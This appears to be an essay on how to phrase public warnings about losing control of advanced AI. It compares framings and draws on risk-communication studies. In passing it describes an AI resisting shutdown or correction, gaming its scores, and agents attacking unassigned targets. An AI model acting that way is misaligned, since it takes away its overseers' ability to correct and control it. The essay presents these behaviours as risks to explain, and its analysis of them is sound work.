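Safety campaigners have long shared Krueger's worry. *Injuries are not accidents* argues that the word "accident" describes random events and may partly explain why prevention gets so little priority in public health. The phrase "freak accident" may be more worrying. *'It was a freak accident'* examined 250 American news stories that used the phrase and found a clear message about prevention in fewer than 10 per cent. Since every story used the phrase, the study can't show that it caused the omission, but a speaker who wants new safety rules has no reason to risk using it.

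Believing that accidents are preventable can also make regulation seem less necessary. Girasek cites research in which people considered controllable hazards less risky and less in need of strict regulation. Someone who hears "AI accident" may assume that a competent company will prevent it without any new law.

### Explaining the competition

Krueger would rather explain the structure that makes a catastrophe likely. He argued that people who think in terms of accidents conclude that developers should just be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will push developers to be less careful. He also expected more people to find the structural explanation plausible.

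This explanation points to a remedy the three grid firms needed, which is rules that bind every company. An experiment on road deaths offers some support. Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues gave people differently worded news reports about crashes. According to BikePGH's tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), reports that connected one crash with others helped readers identify other causes and increased support for pavements, crossings and lower speeds.

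The structural explanation conveys the cause less clearly, because competition also explains polluted rivers and unsafe toys. A listener can understand the race without learning that the winner's AI might resist its makers. "Structural" also sounds to Shah as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong, which is close to the fault Krueger found with "accident".

Krueger's defenders can say that people already understand competition, so only the AI needs explaining. Some catastrophes are also hard to describe without referring to competition. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side tells its AI to win and the two systems wipe out humanity in the crossfire, which he counted as neither an accident nor misuse.

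### Saying it bluntly

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who think AI may kill everyone should say so plainly and without embarrassment. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they managed to say was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material, which turned a warning about superintelligence into one about weapons. The official's own worries were "much bigger than that" and included a superintelligence that wipes people out, in a process that could start within three years.

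Soares advises people whose real worry is superintelligence against saying, for example, that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. He is right by the standard used here, because a listener who thought bioterrorism was the speaker's main concern would be wrong about the cause, the intent and the remedy.

Soares also thinks that timid wording led politicians to misread SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction. In his view, politicians took the bill for an attempt to protect established companies from competitors. He finds this understandable, because people who thought everyone was about to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. One of the drafters concluded that a milder bill might have survived. Soares admits that the outcome fits both views.

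A blunt warning can still be vague. One of the sentences he recommends is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." The listener learns how worried the speaker is, but not what would cause the death. Someone who already thinks of AI as a weapon could agree with the sentence while still thinking of misuse.

Bluntness can also make people surer than the evidence allows. After Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Kestin and Soares also asked people to rate their confidence in their estimates from 1 to 5. Average confidence rose most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 across the whole audience. The researchers' median of 5 per cent isn't directly comparable, because the 2023 survey was older and didn't ask them to assume that AI companies would go largely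 unimpeded. But a newcomer who left unaware that many experts gave much lower figures had an incomplete picture.

Soares can answer that listeners can't weigh a warning if the speaker hides how serious it is. He advises people to state their own belief, so someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent can say that plainly too. One commenter worried that when speakers treat disputed claims as obvious, listeners may wonder whether they are being taken for idiots. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious to them when it wasn't.

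### Starting from jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation would instead start with harms that are much easier to relate to, such as a threatened job or a teenager who confides in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They hope public pressure over the more relatable harms will bring safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They acknowledge that they are borrowing the psychology from other subjects and that no experiment has shown that it applies to warnings about AI.

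*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, makes a similar argument from a British trial. The Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and scored their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But jobs came first in Seismic's American test, so it isn't clear which familiar harm a campaigner should start with.

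Talking about harms such as chatbots' effects on teenagers may well be the best way to get people to act, but it doesn't explain accident risk. A mother who hears about these harms may learn nothing false, but if the speaker adds that AI could end humanity, she may assume that chatbots are how it would happen. Senator Blumenthal connected a warning about humanity's survival to unemployment without anyone prompting him.

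She may also support a remedy that doesn't reduce the larger danger. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers and barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. The ban may address a parent's fear, but it won't help a company control a more capable system.

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that campaigns could stall at age limits or symbolic bans. They want campaigners to deliberately connect each harm to broader rules. Their case doesn't depend on every voter understanding loss of control. People who cared separately about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually supported a shared agenda called "the environment", and something similar could happen with AI.

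An independent auditor could check for both kinds of harm, but auditors check what the rules require, and rules written for worried parents would have them check what chatbots say to children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concedes that its least proven claim is the step from familiar harms to safeguards on the most advanced AI.

### Starting from the listener's own work

Some speakers begin with a problem the listener already handles, which for an official might be a national security emergency. The phrase makes AI sound like part of the official's job. It also avoids an argument about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or only most people, a distinction that would make little difference to what the government should do. People who favour this opening accept that they must then explain how the AI itself could cause the emergency.

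An official who hears loss of control described as a national security problem may well end up thinking about China. Soares recounts an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too or whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He had evidently understood the question, but he turned to a rival state within a few sentences, even though nobody had described the problem to him as one of national security.

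A speaker addressing engineers can start with ordinary failures of current systems, such as an AI that scores well without doing the job or damages something its designers forgot to mention. The speaker then asks what the same fault would do in a far more capable system. People who use this approach report that engineers often conclude on their own that the result could be catastrophic. The approach also makes the lack of intent clear, because people understand that engineers don't want bugs in their own systems.

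Engineers may also conclude that their colleagues will fix the faults along the way, as they usually do. Most faults don't act to prevent their own repair, but this one might. To explain why, the speaker has to describe a system that treats correction as an obstacle. Engineers' experience with ordinary software won't help them much in understanding such a system. The incidents of 2026 make the explanation easier. An engineer who knows about the Hugging Face incident has a real example of agents attacking targets nobody had given them.

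### One warning in five styles

Suppose a speaker wants to give this warning:

> Companies train AI systems to pursue goals, but they can't reliably check which goals the systems have learned. A much more capable system might pursue a goal nobody gave it and stop people from switching it off. It could kill a great many people, though nobody wanted that. Experts disagree about how likely this is.

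The table rewrites it in each style, with separate versions of the last one for an official and an engineer.

| Style | Warning |
|---|---|
| Accident | Advanced AI could cause an industrial accident far bigger than any before. A company could build a system that does something its engineers never intended, and they might not be able to stop it in time. |
| Structural | AI companies are racing one another. A company that takes the time to make sure it can control its next system may lose to one that doesn't. Sooner or later, one of them may build something nobody can stop. |
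| Blunt | AI companies are trying to build machines far smarter than people. If they succeed, everyone will probably die. They should stop. |
| Jobs and children | AI could take your job, and your children may be confiding in a chatbot. The companies responsible are now building much more powerful systems, and they may not be able to control them. |
| Own work, for an official | AI could cause a national security emergency. A system could break into military networks and power stations, and the government might be unable to stop it. |
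| Own work, for an engineer | AI systems already find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. A far more capable system with the same fault could do enormous damage and be very hard to switch off. |

Nobody has tested these versions. The next table predicts, from their wording alone, what a listener would take away.

| Style | What a listener would probably get right | What a listener might get wrong |
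|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody intends the harm, and precautions would help. | It would be a breakdown that ends by itself, and a careful company could prevent it alone. |
| Structural | Every company is under pressure to cut corners, so they all need the same rules. | The product is dangerous in some ordinary way, and nobody in particular is responsible. |
| Blunt | The speaker fears the worst and wants the companies to stop. | The machines would hate people, or somebody would use them to kill. Experts agree that this is likely. |
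| Jobs and children | The companies are building systems they may not be able to control. | "Control" is about employers and chatbots, and job protection and age limits would solve the problem. |
| Own work, for an official | The danger is serious, and the government has a part in preventing it. | A foreign state would be behind it, and better cyber defence would be enough. |
| Own work, for an engineer | The fault comes from how developers train the system, not from malice. | It is an ordinary bug, and somebody will fix it in time. |

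The accident and engineering versions stay closest to the original. The speaker could correct most of what they get wrong by adding that the system might act to stop people from switching it off. The official's version needs a sentence saying that no foreign government is involved. Only the blunt version gives any idea of likelihood, and it leaves out the disagreement among experts.

### Practices that follow from the standard

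A speaker should name whoever or whatever acts, here both the AI system and the company that built it. Goddard and colleagues tested this kind of change in crash reports by adding "by a car" to a sentence about a pedestrian's death. They found that the wording of reports affected whom readers blamed, according to Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020). But naming only the machine isn't enough. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, asks why people say that a car hit a person but never that a hammer did. "The AI deleted the database" similarly leaves out the company. For AI, however, Hou and colleagues found that wording had little or no effect on whom readers blamed.

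The warning should also state that nobody wants the harm. No experiment has tested this with warnings about AI, but the nearest evidence, Girasek's survey, suggests that most Americans would understand this from "by accident". "Though nobody wanted that" is safer with listeners who might think of an accident as something minor.

Explaining how an accident could happen leaves the listener less to fill in. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that merely stating that a risk exists is not effective communication, because it ignores how the audience will receive the message. The climate study supports explaining the cause, but only indirectly, because it found a correlation and some people may choose a policy first and then a cause that fits it. It is unknown how much of the mechanism a warning about AI needs to explain.

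Speakers who fear both misuse and loss of control should discuss misuse in a separate sentence and propose a separate remedy for it. Nobody has tested whether this helps listeners distinguish the two dangers or just reminds them of terrorists.

An uncertain risk needs to be explained with a number and some context. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that a risk can seem less likely when people hear that 90 per cent of the time it will not happen than when they hear that 10 per cent of the time it will. The paper recommends the second wording because the first may encourage people to take risks. A speaker who wants only to be understood can give both wordings, along with the range of expert opinion. Behavioural economists have studied such effects in other fields, but nobody seems to have tested for them in warnings about losing control of AI.

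Speakers should also avoid arguing that even a tiny chance deserves attention, unless they think the chance is tiny. According to a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, people hear that argument often and have learned to ignore it. It also misleads them about how large the speaker thinks the chance is.

The last practice is to ask the listener to restate the point, for example with "What would you say I'm worried about?" This takes a few seconds, and the reply may show that the listener is picturing a terrorist, a hateful robot or an employer with new software. Nobody has measured how well this works for AI warnings, but unlike with the other practices, the speaker learns straight away whether this particular listener has understood.

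### Finding out what listeners already believe

A campaign or a government has to write its warning before it hears any replies, so it can't correct each listener as a speaker can in conversation. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues developed the mental-models approach for writing such warnings. They define a mental model as the set of concepts a person uses to understand a hazard and draw conclusions about it. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* explains that earlier approaches assumed people knew nothing about a hazard beforehand and needed only numbers. But if someone's mental model of AI catastrophe includes a villain, telling them that the risk is 10 per cent won't change that.

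*New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* sets out how the method works:

1. Researchers establish from the scientific literature what would lead to the best decisions.
2. They interview and survey the intended audience to learn how people actually decide and where they go wrong.
3. They design a message that deals with those weaknesses and builds on what people already do well.
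4. They test whether the message improves understanding and helps people to get the results they want.

*Communicating Arsenic's Risks* describes a case involving arsenic in food and water. The researchers interviewed scientists and officials to build an "expert model" of the risks. While developing and evaluating a website, they also interviewed community members and partner organisations and compared their beliefs with this model.

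Nobody seems to have used the full method on warnings about losing control of AI. The expert model would be harder to build than the one for arsenic, because AI experts disagree about whether a system could escape control at all. It would need to mark each point of disagreement, such as whether developers would notice the wrong goal in time, so that the warning didn't present one side's view as settled.

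Interviewers would then ask people how AI might cause a disaster, without mentioning robots or terrorists first. If most people described a weapon, the warning should open by saying that nobody wants the harm. If they described Skynet, the warning should explain early that a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. If they said somebody would just switch the AI off, most of the warning should explain why that might not work.
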